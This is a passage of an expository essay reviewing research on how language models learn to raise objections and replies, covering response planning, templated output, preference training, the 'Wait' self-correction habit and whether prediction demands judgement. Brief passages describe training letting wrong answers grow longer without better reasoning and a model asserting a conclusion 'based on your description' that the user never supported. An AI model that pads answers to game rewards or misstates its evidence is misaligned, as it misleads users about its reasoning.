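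Miao and Kan repeated this for 13 relations, including contrast, concession, reason and result. Any two relations shared 80 to 120 of their 200 most important connections. Connections found with one collection of texts also worked on others that label relations differently. So even a small, old model can represent how two statements relate separately from what they are about, which SCIgen's grammar can't do. But because the model had extra training on the task, the experiment doesn't show how well pretraining alone teaches the relations. The model also only had to choose between two endings, one of which obviously didn't fit.

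*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder, reversed version of the task, in which models must use connecting words to infer facts about invented things. For example, someone who reads "it is a wug, but it can fly" can infer that most wugs can't fly, without having heard of wugs before. The paper tested 17 models on 8,880 items. Training models to reason improved their results on most of the connecting words, but all the models struggled with words that express concession, such as "although". Writers often use these words when they grant part of an objection but keep their thesis. A model can evidently produce "although" in the right place and still be poor at working out what it implies about an unfamiliar subject.

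### How far ahead the model has the reply

A human author often has the reply ready before writing the objection. It is less clear whether a model does, since it produces one token at a time. Its internal activity at a given token could contain information about much later text, and researchers look for this by training small programs, called probes, to predict features of that later text from the activity.

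Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on models that had processed a prompt but not yet produced any of the answer. The probes predicted the answer's length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, which animal a story would introduce, which option the model would choose after explaining itself, whether its answer would be correct, and whether it would judge a statement's truth correctly. On the last four tasks, which had fixed options, the probes did better than chance for both base models and models with later training. Predicted lengths and numbers of steps also correlated with the real ones, but noticeably less in base models. Pretraining therefore seems to give a model some advance information about the content of its answer, while later training seems to add much of the information about length and number of steps.

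Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how long their answers would be. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the other models did only slightly better, although a probe could predict the length fairly well from the models' internal activity. A model's description of its upcoming answer is therefore weak evidence of what the answer will be like.

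The break between two paragraphs is a more natural place to look for signs of a coming reply. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova et al., 2025) took the internal activity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at such breaks and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from it. The reconstruction was at least in the right general subject area 76% of the time, compared with 4% for text generated without any information and 51% for a copy of the model given only the paragraph's first ten tokens. The same method got a moderate amount of detail right only 3% of the time. A second method did so 15% of the time, and revealing the first five tokens gave 17%. Attempts to reconstruct an outline of the whole answer from the end of the prompt recovered the general subject and little else.

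In a different model, with 9 billion parameters, Pochinkov and colleagues measured how closely text reconstructed from each token resembled the next paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to have had little information about the next paragraph's subject until it reached the break, even in tests where the two paragraphs were about entirely different things. If the same is true of arguments, a small model writes an objection before it has much information about the reply. Having a good answer wouldn't be the reason it produced that objection, as it tends to be for human authors, but the model could still produce mostly answerable objections because those are the ones in print.

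These results call for caution, partly because information that a probe can find may have no effect on what the model writes, as *Where's the Plan?* (2026) stresses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition of planning, which requires the model's internal representation of a later word both to cause that word and to shape the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is planning to write "accountant" should already prefer "an" to "a". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were better at this kind of planning. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often had a rhyme ready in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models trained on text from an artificial grammar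 mostly represent the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a network represent later steps too.

All these models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and planning seems to increase with size. Models that write a reasoning trace also have a simpler way to plan, without a hidden plan. They can list several objections with possible replies in the trace and then put the best pair in the essay.

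### Templates in the output

If models learn form from their training text, the forms in their output should be common in that text. Shaib and colleagues could check this for OLMo because its training data is public. They listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six parts of speech in a 10-billion-token sample of the data. About 75% of the templates in the model's output were on the list, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. The templates also ranked higher on the list, with a median rank of about 340 compared with 9,650 for the other sequences.

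This evidence is weaker than it looks, because templates are by definition the most frequent sequences in the output, and sequences that are frequent in one body of English are likely to be frequent in another. A better comparison would be with the templates in human writing. The paper's abstract gives 35% as the comparison figure for human-authored text, but according to the section that reports the experiment, the comparison was with random sequences.

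Shaib and colleagues compared how often models and people use templates. On average across the models they tested, 95% of film review summaries contained at least one six-part template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. For summaries of medical evidence, the figures were 88% for models and 83% for people. Medical reviews follow strict conventions, so people writing them use templates nearly as often as models do. Much philosophy is conventional too, so a formulaic sentence is poor evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it.

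Some of the extra regularity could come from how programs pick tokens. If the first word decides which move comes next in the example with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, greedy decoding would produce an immediate reply to every objection, although only 80% of objections in the record get one. A temperature of 0.5 would produce an immediate reply 96% of the time. But token selection can't be the whole explanation, because when Shaib and colleagues varied the temperature and similar settings for OLMo's film summaries, the share containing a template stayed between about 96% and 98%.

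In one case, the language model OLMo kept the form of a training text but changed its content. Researchers gave it the beginnings of passages that occur many times in its training data. In one passage, the average industrial rent in a place called Peterson is $5.94 per square foot. OLMo reproduced the sentence almost exactly but with the wrong rent, $13.92, and the result was just as well formed.

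*QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares texts by a kind of structure that is closer to objections and replies than parts of speech are. It treats each stretch of text as the answer to an unstated question, such as "Why has the secret been kept?" Two documents have similar structures if they answer the same questions in the same order, even if they are about different things. The study compared 90 documents by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 10 by people. One prompt asked for a story in which the head of NASA explains to the incoming president why the Earth's flatness is a secret. Another changed the secret to the Earth being the centre of the solar system. The models wrote nearly the same plot for both, in which an official briefs a leader, justifies the deception and reflects on the burden of keeping it. Neither prompt asked for a conversation, and a person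 who answered the first one wrote a series of memories instead.

Pairs of documents by different models shared between 0.8 and 1.2 two-part sequences on average. Pairs of one model and one human document shared 0.3 for Gemini, 0.4 for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Claude, so the gap is clear for the first two models and small for Claude. There were only ten human documents, and the method is rough. Six linguistics students who matched passages by hand agreed only moderately with the program, and didn't agree closely with one another.

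Templates also appear in the order of moves. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) studies replies to people who want sympathy. The models tended to begin by paraphrasing what the person had written and saying that the person's feelings made sense. A few fixed sequences of such moves described the models' replies well, and longer sequences still fit the models' replies better than human ones. The same sequences also fit a second set of replies that the researchers hadn't used to find them.

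*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compares how models and two groups of people argue in essays. The models spread their rhetorical devices more evenly through the text. The paper interprets this as habit, since a writer responding to the needs of the argument would use more devices in some places than in others. Most essays in every group ended by resolving the issue, including about two thirds of the human essays and three quarters of the models', a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The groups did differ significantly in how often their essays ended by leaving the question open. The paper suggests that a phrase like "remains an open question" may be a surface pattern that models use whether or not the evidence leaves the question open.

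### What the mechanism predicts

If this account is right, the prompt should determine which form appears. A base model continues the text it is given, and the same thesis can appear in different kinds of text. "In this paper I argue that lying is wrong" makes an objection and a reply likely within a few pages. "Unpopular opinion: lying is wrong" makes a comment thread likely, where objections may go unanswered. A model can produce either continuation without changing its estimate of whether lying is wrong, or without having an estimate at all.

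The form should also carry over to subjects that nobody has written about. Given the thesis that museums should lend paintings to prisons, a model can produce an objection about damage and a reply that distinguishes originals from copies, even if no such essay exists. It needs the order of moves, the cue phrases and some general knowledge about paintings. The reply should stay on the same topic as the objection, because published replies nearly always do and because attention lets the words of the objection affect the prediction of the reply. This shared topic is the main improvement over SCIgen, and it makes the text much more convincing.

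Induction heads, parallel structures and connections that handle "but" don't require a reply to be sound. They would support the bad reply to the objection about novelists, which concerns speech and print, about as well as the good one, which concerns presenting stories as true. If a model gives the good reply a higher probability, that must be because the reply is already in the written record or because the model has learned something about which replies work. Whether the loss rewards learning that is a separate question.

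## How later training changes the form

If a model reproduced the patterns of human writing perfectly, essays sampled from its word probabilities would use each move, such as raising an objection or replying to one, about as often as people do in the same kind of text. If the rates differ greatly, the model may be imitating a different kind of writing from the one researchers compare it with, or later training may have changed the form.

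### People and models on the same debates

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by language models in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in *Room for Debate*, a New York Times series in which several invited writers answered the same question, and 448 longer responses from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. In the plain condition, a model received only the question and brief instructions. In another, it had to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible. In a third, it had to write as a particular contributor, using a sketch of that person's main claim, background and tone.

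The models mostly argued for the same things. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically answered that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease and stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued for something similar, while others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. Across the Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In *Boston Review* the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

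These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because Kim and colleagues compared individual people with one representative argument per model, and choosing a representative discards a model's more unusual answers. When they asked the models for variety, the unique share in the Times debates rose to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini). Each model still missed about half of the distinct human arguments.

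The models' essays also hedged more. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models'. On Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five models wrote a thesis that conceded it could modernize government services and then warned about democratic accountability or regulation.

### The order of the moves

Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label every paragraph with its role or roles. The labels include thesis, support, counterclaim (an objection), rebuttal (a reply), concession, and proposal (a recommendation about what someone should do). The table gives some of the results for the plain condition. The first five rows show how often, in percent, the second role follows the first, and the last two count sequences per 100 runs of three paragraphs.

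| Pattern | Times, people | Times, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support, then more support | 50.5 | 36.0 | 54.5 | 29.7 |
| Support, then proposal | 12.3 | 29.4 | 7.2 | 17.7 |
| Rebuttal, then another rebuttal | 21.2 | 10.9 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Rebuttal, then proposal | 18.2 | 36.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| Concession, then proposal | 14.6 | 28.5 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
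| Thesis, support, rebuttal | 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Thesis, support, proposal | 1.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In both collections, the sequence of thesis, support and rebuttal is about three times as common in the models' essays as in people's. The models also move on sooner than people do from giving reasons to saying what should happen. Their replies differ between the collections. In the short Times essays they tend to reply once and then make a proposal, while in *Boston Review* they continue a rebuttal into the next paragraph more often than people do. The *Boston Review* forums may encourage this, since each begins with a lead essay for respondents to rebut.

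Telling the models to vary the flow of the argument as well as its content did little to change the form. In the Times debates, about 90% of the paragraphs in the resulting essays were straightforward argumentation, rather than explanation, narrative or description, compared with 71.5% for humans.

The labels are a weakness of the study. Two of the researchers labelled 83 paragraphs by hand and gave exactly the same roles to 54.2% of them. Gemini's labels matched the ones they then agreed on 51.3% of the time. This test is strict, because a paragraph can have several roles and all of them have to match, but it still leaves a lot of error. Random errors would mostly make the differences between people and models look smaller, but errors that depend on style could create false differences. Stab and Gurevych's classifier tended to miss opposing arguments that lacked the usual phrases. If Gemini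 has the same weakness, and models use those phrases more reliably than people, it would find more rebuttals in the models' essays even if people rebut just as often.

Paragraph length could also account for some of the gap. An essay usually states its thesis once. A single sequence of thesis, support and rebuttal gives a five-paragraph essay, which has three runs of three paragraphs, a rate of 33 per 100 runs, but gives a ten-paragraph essay, which has eight, a rate of only 12.5. If the newspaper's contributors wrote shorter paragraphs than the models, their rate would be lower for that reason alone.

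In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) avoided comparing different writers by having models improve arguments that people had already written, including Stab and Gurevych's student essays. In those essays, the most common change made by the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, was merging sentences, which it did about three times per essay. Across models, the longer texts generally became shorter, and an automatic parser found fewer levels of structure in them, while the very short texts became about 40% longer. So the models changed the form of an argument even when a person had written the first draft.

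### What a model wrote before preference training

Neither study includes a base model, so neither can show which stage of training is responsible. A much older text gives some idea of what a base model's arguments looked like. In September 2020, the *Guardian* published an opinion piece by GPT-3, which had been prompted to convince readers that they had nothing to fear from AI. Human editors assembled the piece from eight outputs. According to the follow-up article, some of the outputs did not keep to the word limit or contained random lists found on the internet.

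*How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?* analyses the result and finds a recognizable argument in nine of the seventeen paragraphs. It examines five of these arguments in detail. They are of familiar types, such as arguments from authority, similarity and definition, but the paper judges only one acceptable, that GPT-3 is a servant of humans because it only does what humans program it to do. Another, that humans need not worry because they have nothing to fear, is circular. The argument from authority cites an unnamed American reader who had found the writing entertaining.

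GPT-3 had learned a range of argument types from its pretraining, but it was bad at using them consistently to support one thesis. The analysts set aside two further passages because they contained arguments against the claim GPT-3 was supposed to defend. A model from 2026 given the same task would almost certainly argue for the assigned claim throughout and raise any objection where it could answer it. Some of that improvement may come from later training, but GPT-3 also differs from current models in size and training data, and editors chose which parts of its output to print.

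Comparing a current model with its own base version would be fairer, though many recent base models have learned from more than human writing. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether several base models would try to answer 500 mathematics questions or just continue the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer without a template that described a conversation with an assistant. Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every question without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in pretraining. If so, a base model can already have some of the habits that later training would normally teach.

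### Preference training, sampling and typicality

Preference training would favour the form of models' essays if the scores that guide it favoured that form. To test whether such scores do, Kim and colleagues used six automatic evaluators on 550 pairs of essays, one by a person and one by a model, in which both made the same main argument. Two reward models trained on general human preferences favoured the model's essay in all 140 debates. Three evaluators that use a language model as the judge, including one that rates the quality of the argument in detail, favoured it in 89% to 96% of debates. The sixth, a reward model trained on preferences about creative writing, was evenly split. All six also tended to favour essays whose main argument other writers shared over essays whose main argument was unique, though for the creative-writing model this tendency wasn't statistically significant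 among human essays.

Training a model on scores like these would push it towards the kind of essay the five models already write. But this is only indirect evidence that preference training caused the form. The evaluators scored whole essays, so they may have rewarded clear sentences or a direct answer to the question, regardless of the order of moves. No people judged the pairs. And if developers trained the five models on similar preferences, we would expect high scores whether or not that training also changed the order of moves.

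The regularity must come mostly from the models' probabilities, not from how words were sampled. A low sampling temperature makes a model's most common choices even more common, but Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 for all five models, which means drawing words in proportion to their probabilities.

Preference training can have the same effect as a low temperature, however, if raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they like a text better the more familiar it seems. Kim and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but don't test it. The mathematics is simple. When training maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible result is

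new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward is just α × log(old probability), so that more typical answers score higher. Then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, training squares every probability and rescales the results, just as a temperature of 0.5 does. If the choice of move were the whole answer, with the earlier invented probabilities of 0.80 for a reply, 0.15 for another objection and 0.05 for anything else, the probability of a reply would rise to 0.96. A program could then sample at a temperature of 1.0 and still produce text that looks as if it were sampled at a much lower temperature.

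But a typicality bias of this kind doesn't explain the Times figures well. Raising probabilities to a power exaggerates the existing order of preference and never reverses it. After a rebuttal, people write another rebuttal slightly more often than a proposal (21.2% against 18.2%). Models write a proposal more than three times as often as another rebuttal. After support, people write more support about half the time, so a model that exaggerated their habits would do so even more, and the models do it less. (This treats each step separately. Training acts on whole answers, where the effects could combine in more complicated ways.)

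Either something rewards proposals in particular, or the models are exaggerating the habits of other writers. The first is plausible because someone who asks an assistant about a public controversy may want to know what should happen, and raters may mark down an answer that lacks a recommendation. The second is plausible because the record also contains policy memos and school essays, which get to their recommendations sooner than newspaper columns do. Giving the same debate questions to base models would help to decide between these explanations, as would removing the proposals from a set of essays and measuring how far their reward scores fall.

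### Where "Wait" comes from

The reasoning trace that a model writes before its answer is full of objections to steps it has just written, such as "Wait, is that correct?" In a published paper, the author has usually selected an objection because there is a reply to it. Nobody has selected the objections in a trace this way, and when one succeeds, the model goes back and changes the step. People also do this when they work something out, but they normally delete the mistake and the correction before publishing.

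In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported the surprising result that one of its models had learned by itself to reconsider its reasoning. DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts how the resulting model, R1-Zero, reached what DeepSeek called an "aha moment" during training, when it began to go back over what it had already written, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively".

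Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero's base model and found that it already reconsidered its work. In one solution about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. The stage direction suggests that it learned to do this from informal writing, not from mathematics textbooks. R1-Zero reconsidered more often than the base model, but its answers were not reliably more accurate when it did.

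Base models seldom use this form unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports a rate of about 0.6% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues found it more widely, partly because they sampled eight answers to each question and counted the question if any of the eight contained it.

A base model can be much better at continuing a self-objection than at starting one. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested this with 40 copies of OLMo-2 models saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers gave each copy worked solutions with planted errors, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. One small model, after about 200 billion tokens of training, continued with "we forgot the cow!" and got the right answer. Across six sets of problems, models recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of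 copy and problem set. When the errors were the models' own, they did so in 154 of 240. One success among hundreds or thousands of problems is an easy standard to meet, but accuracy on the planted errors also rose steadily with more pretraining.

The researchers also tried leaving the word out, and replacing it with the full admission "Wait, I made a mistake". On one set of arithmetic problems, the results for "Wait," alone fitted a simple formula:

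accuracy = e × (accuracy after the admission) + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no prompt, when the model doesn't mention an error)

Here e is the share of cases in which the model goes on to write that it made an error. Adding "Wait," helped to the extent that it led the model to write this. When it did, the model performed about as well as when the researchers supplied the admission. One would expect this from next-token prediction, since people who write "Wait," in the middle of a calculation have usually noticed a problem.

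### What reinforcement learning does with the word

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In OLMo-3, it appeared about once per 25,000 tokens after the main part of pretraining and about once per 250 after mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data that included reasoning traces. The timing suggests that the traces caused the increase, although the study didn't test this by training without them. Fine-tuning on traces had a similar effect in other models, and 13 of the 14 whose base model didn't use the word began using it.

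Reinforcement learning seldom introduced the word "wait" into models that hardly ever wrote it before. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from such base models. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. One 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, while it used "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't replace it. These models may still have checked their work in ways that a word search can't detect.

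When a base model already used the word "Wait", the effect of later training depended on the recipe. The OLMo-3 developers' recipe raised its frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, while a different recipe, applied to the same base model for 400 steps, slightly reduced it. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with the word. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word appeared nowhere in more than three million tokens of output. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't by itself preserve the form of self-objection.

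In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made the word "wait" more common, especially after errors. Kou and colleagues planted an arithmetic error in some partial solutions, left matching ones correct, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct passages. Afterwards, it appeared after 73.7% of the errors and 25.4% of the correct passages.

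Longer traces are weaker evidence that a model has learned to reconsider. Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in GRPO, the training method DeepSeek used, which scores each answer against others to the same question and then divides the result by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training can make wrong answers longer without improving the reasoning. The flaw probably doesn't fully explain why R1-Zero's answers grew. Both its wrong and its correct answers were about eight times as long as the base model's, and the flaw would tend to shorten correct answers.

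### The self-correction blind spot

If models learn self-objection mainly from examples, models that have seen few examples should seldom do it, even when they could recognize the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models without reasoning training by placing the same error in the user's message and, separately, in the model's own answer. In the paper's example, the model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3. When the experimenter writes that error into the model's answer and lets the model continue, the model ends its answer without correcting the error.

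Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. The models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they could correct in a user's message.

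Tsui blames the demonstrations used in fine-tuning. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained no correction markers (words like "wait", "hmm" or "but"). In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so the difference per word is smaller, but they still contain far more corrections. According to Tsui, the people who write demonstrations and rate answers prefer polished, error-free responses. A model trained on such responses therefore gets almost no examples of someone noticing an error halfway through an answer.

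Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of those traces weren't about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it had learned a general habit of correcting itself. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Adding "But" or "However" helped less.

The 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often models overlook their mistakes in normal use, because the experimenter wrote the errors. When Tsui presented models' real errors as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognize the rest, whether in a user's message or in their own answer. A user's message also invites a response, unlike a finished answer.

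Some models, such as Qwen3-14B, are trained to answer both with and without a reasoning trace. With the trace on, Qwen3-14B recovered from errors planted in its own answers 84.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% with the trace off. Adding "Wait" with the trace off raised the recovery rate to 86.8%.

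## Does predicting a reply require judging whether it works?

Some people think a language model can't predict arguments very well without learning to judge them. If they are right, a model that predicts well has learned more than a stock of familiar arguments and the usual order of objections and replies, and judgement is a by-product of pretraining. This view is much more convincing for some kinds of text than for others.

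### The case for judgement

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the well-known example of a model reading a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective is about to say who committed the crime, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that predicting it well requires understanding the story.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in a 2023 post called "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. Scientists get the numbers they report by running an experiment, but a model has to predict those numbers without running it. So even if no one who wrote the training text was a very good judge of arguments, the loss could still reward a model for becoming one.

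The record also contains many bad arguments, but a model trained on them may still learn when to give sound ones. In "Language Models as Agent Models" (2022), the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that a model can infer from a text what its author probably believes and wants, and use this to predict the rest. If so, a model could learn that careful authors usually give sound replies and careless ones often don't, and continue each kind of text accordingly.

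For objections and replies, the argument has three premises:

1. What follows an objection in the written record depends partly on whether the objection is good, and what follows a reply depends partly on whether the reply works.
2. A predictor that can tell good from bad will therefore have a lower loss.
3. Training finds such predictors.

The detective novel satisfies the first premise by design, because the novelist chose the culprit and then planted clues. But a reader who ignores the clues can still do better than chance by picking the helpful friend whom nobody suspects. A model's loss is lower when it predicts the right culprit, whether it used this shortcut or reasoned from the clues.

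### How much judgement saves

The second premise can be stated exactly. Let F be the surface features of the text so far, such as its cue phrases and the order of its moves. Let S be whether the reply is sound, and X what comes next. An ideal predictor that uses only F has an average loss of H(X | F), the uncertainty about X that remains once F is known. If it uses S as well, it saves

I(S; X | F) = H(X | F) − H(X | F, S)

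bits. Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information. It is never negative, so being able to judge never hurts an ideal predictor. It is zero if, among texts with the same surface features, authors write on in the same way whether or not the reply is sound.

Suppose 20% of the answers on a mathematics forum are wrong, and readers post a correction after 60% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, after 5% of the right ones. A predictor that can't tell which answers are wrong has to give each the same 16% chance of a correction, and its average loss in predicting whether a correction comes next is about 0.63 bits. A predictor that can tell has an average loss of about 0.42 bits, so judging the answers reduces the loss by about 0.21 bits per answer.

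Suppose half the replies in a set of philosophy papers fail, but their authors nearly always think they work. The authors weaken their thesis after 3% of the failed replies and 2% of the successful ones. Judging whether a reply works then saves about 0.0007 bits per reply, nearly 300 times less than on the forum.

Even on the forum, a predictor can get part of the saving without judging the answers. Suppose 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones have a sloppy layout, and readers react to the mistakes, not to the layout. A predictor that uses the layout gets almost half of the 0.21 bits without checking any mathematics. Judging the answers can then save only the remaining 0.11 bits. The more signs of this kind a model has learned, the less it gains from checking the reply itself.

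The formula covers what comes after a reply, but judging whether a reply works could also help to predict the reply itself. The objection about novelists has a good reply, about presenting stories as true, and a bad one, about speech. If the two are equally likely on the surface but 90% of authors choose the good one, a predictor that can distinguish them by quality has an average loss 0.53 bits lower than one that can't. This benefit depends on authors choosing replies because they are sound, but not on anyone correcting bad replies. If each reply is instead the favourite of a different school of philosophers, inferring the author's school improves prediction more, as Andreas's account would suggest.

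### Mathematics, forums and disputes that never close

A model can gain little by spotting false steps in finished mathematics, because there are few of them. This is true even though mathematics looks like the best case for the argument, since mathematicians agree about whether a step is valid and a false step usually causes trouble a few lines later. Spotting errors can't save a model more bits than the uncertainty about whether each step is sound. In a textbook with errors in 1% of its steps, that is 0.08 bits per step, even if a correction followed every error. Mathematicians also tend to replace a faulty paper with a corrected version, so the error and the correction seldom appear in the same text. Training on finished mathematics mostly rewards a model for choosing a valid next step, because nearly all the steps in it are valid.

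Reasoning traces leave errors in. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 writes "wait" much more often after a planted error than after a correct passage. At the rates they measured after reinforcement learning, if half the passages contained errors, spotting them would save about 0.18 bits in predicting whether "wait" comes soon. Developers now train models on many reasoning traces, so judging whether a passage is correct probably helps predict what follows more often than it did when models learned only from human writing.

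People on forums challenge right answers as well as wrong ones. The Monty Hall problem is a famous example from before the web. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. In 1990 the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered, correctly, that switching wins two times in three. Thousands of readers, including some with doctorates, wrote to say that she was wrong. A model could predict those letters better if it knew that her answer was right but looked wrong. But it lowers its loss by predicting the letters, even though they are mistaken, and a model that writes what it predicts would write a mistaken letter too.

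So the first premise often holds for what readers believe, but only indirectly for what is true. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes language models for a built-in appeal to popularity, because they repeat ideas that are common enough in their training data as if being common made them true.

On Reddit's Change My View forum, people post an opinion and say whether any of the responses changed their mind. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, trained small models to predict from an opinion and a rebuttal whether the rebuttal would succeed. The best result was 56.7% accuracy. Larger models might do better, and a sound rebuttal can fail to persuade a stubborn person. Still, accuracy would probably be higher if soundness had a strong and obvious effect on what people write next.

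Philosophical disputes are the hardest case. An author who defends free will against an objection moves on to the next section whether or not the defence works. Critics who think it failed say so in other papers, which often end in the critics' own favour. Philosophers still haven't agreed on a verdict after a few centuries of debate, so a model can learn from their writing which replies each kind of philosopher tends to give, but not which replies worked.

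Some objections in philosophy do succeed, such as Gettier's, which led most philosophers to give up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The quality of that objection therefore affected what people wrote afterwards, but a model can predict those later papers by learning that philosophers consider the definition refuted. It doesn't need to see why Gettier's example about the coins works. Judgement would help more with small points on which philosophers agree, such as whether a word has changed its meaning halfway through an argument. Those points are probably where a model learns most about soundness from philosophy.

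### Whether text is enough

Even where judgement would lower the loss, training might not produce it. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the people. It manages small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

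If judging a reply requires knowing what the words mean, this is an objection to the third premise. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the answers to it in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. One is that words refer to things through a chain of use that leads back to them. People can talk about someone they know only by name, and a model might inherit the reference in the same way. Another answer is that meaning comes from the relations between concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and text contains plenty of evidence about how that concept relates to others. Millière and Buckner point out that it is still unclear whether statistical patterns amount to the right kind of relations.

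The answer about concepts seems more relevant to philosophy than to bears. To detect that the reply about speech fails, a model needs to connect lying with a false dose printed on a medicine bottle, and people have written a lot about both lying and false labels. The objection is stronger in science, where a reply about a contaminated sample can be right or wrong because of a fact about the sample that nobody wrote down.

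Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, challenge the third premise more directly. They argue that models only appear to perform abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it, such as from a wet lawn to rain. Models learn from text in which people explain things, so they produce explanations with the right structure but don't check whether the explanations are true.

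Floridi and colleagues give the made-up example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick oil, then adds that the battery is most likely "based on your description". But the user has described only a cold morning, which fits both suggestions. In their view, the model has learned this sentence as a typical conversational move. The example shows how a model can write something that reads like a judgement without having weighed the possibilities.

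They also say of a language model that "it proves nothing". Models do write correct proofs, so this is wrong if it means that they can't. It may only mean that a model writes a proof by choosing probable words, but that leaves open whether choosing them involves judgement. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model can only predict tokens from the fact that training rewarded it for predicting them, which they call the redescription fallacy. Training selects whatever internal processes lower the loss, and those could include checking an inference. Later training also rewards models for things other than predicting tokens.

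The paper by Floridi and colleagues ends with five objections and replies, none of which changes its thesis. Three of the objections come from people who think the paper gives models too much credit. Only one, about models that beat humans on reasoning tests, comes from the other side. The reply is that such models may have seen many similar problems and often fail when the format changes. Floridi and colleagues answer another objection by saying that if developers added an "abduction engine" to a future model, this would support their view that current models lack one. It is hard to see what result would count against the thesis, since success without such an addition counts as pattern matching and success with one counts as evidence that models needed it.

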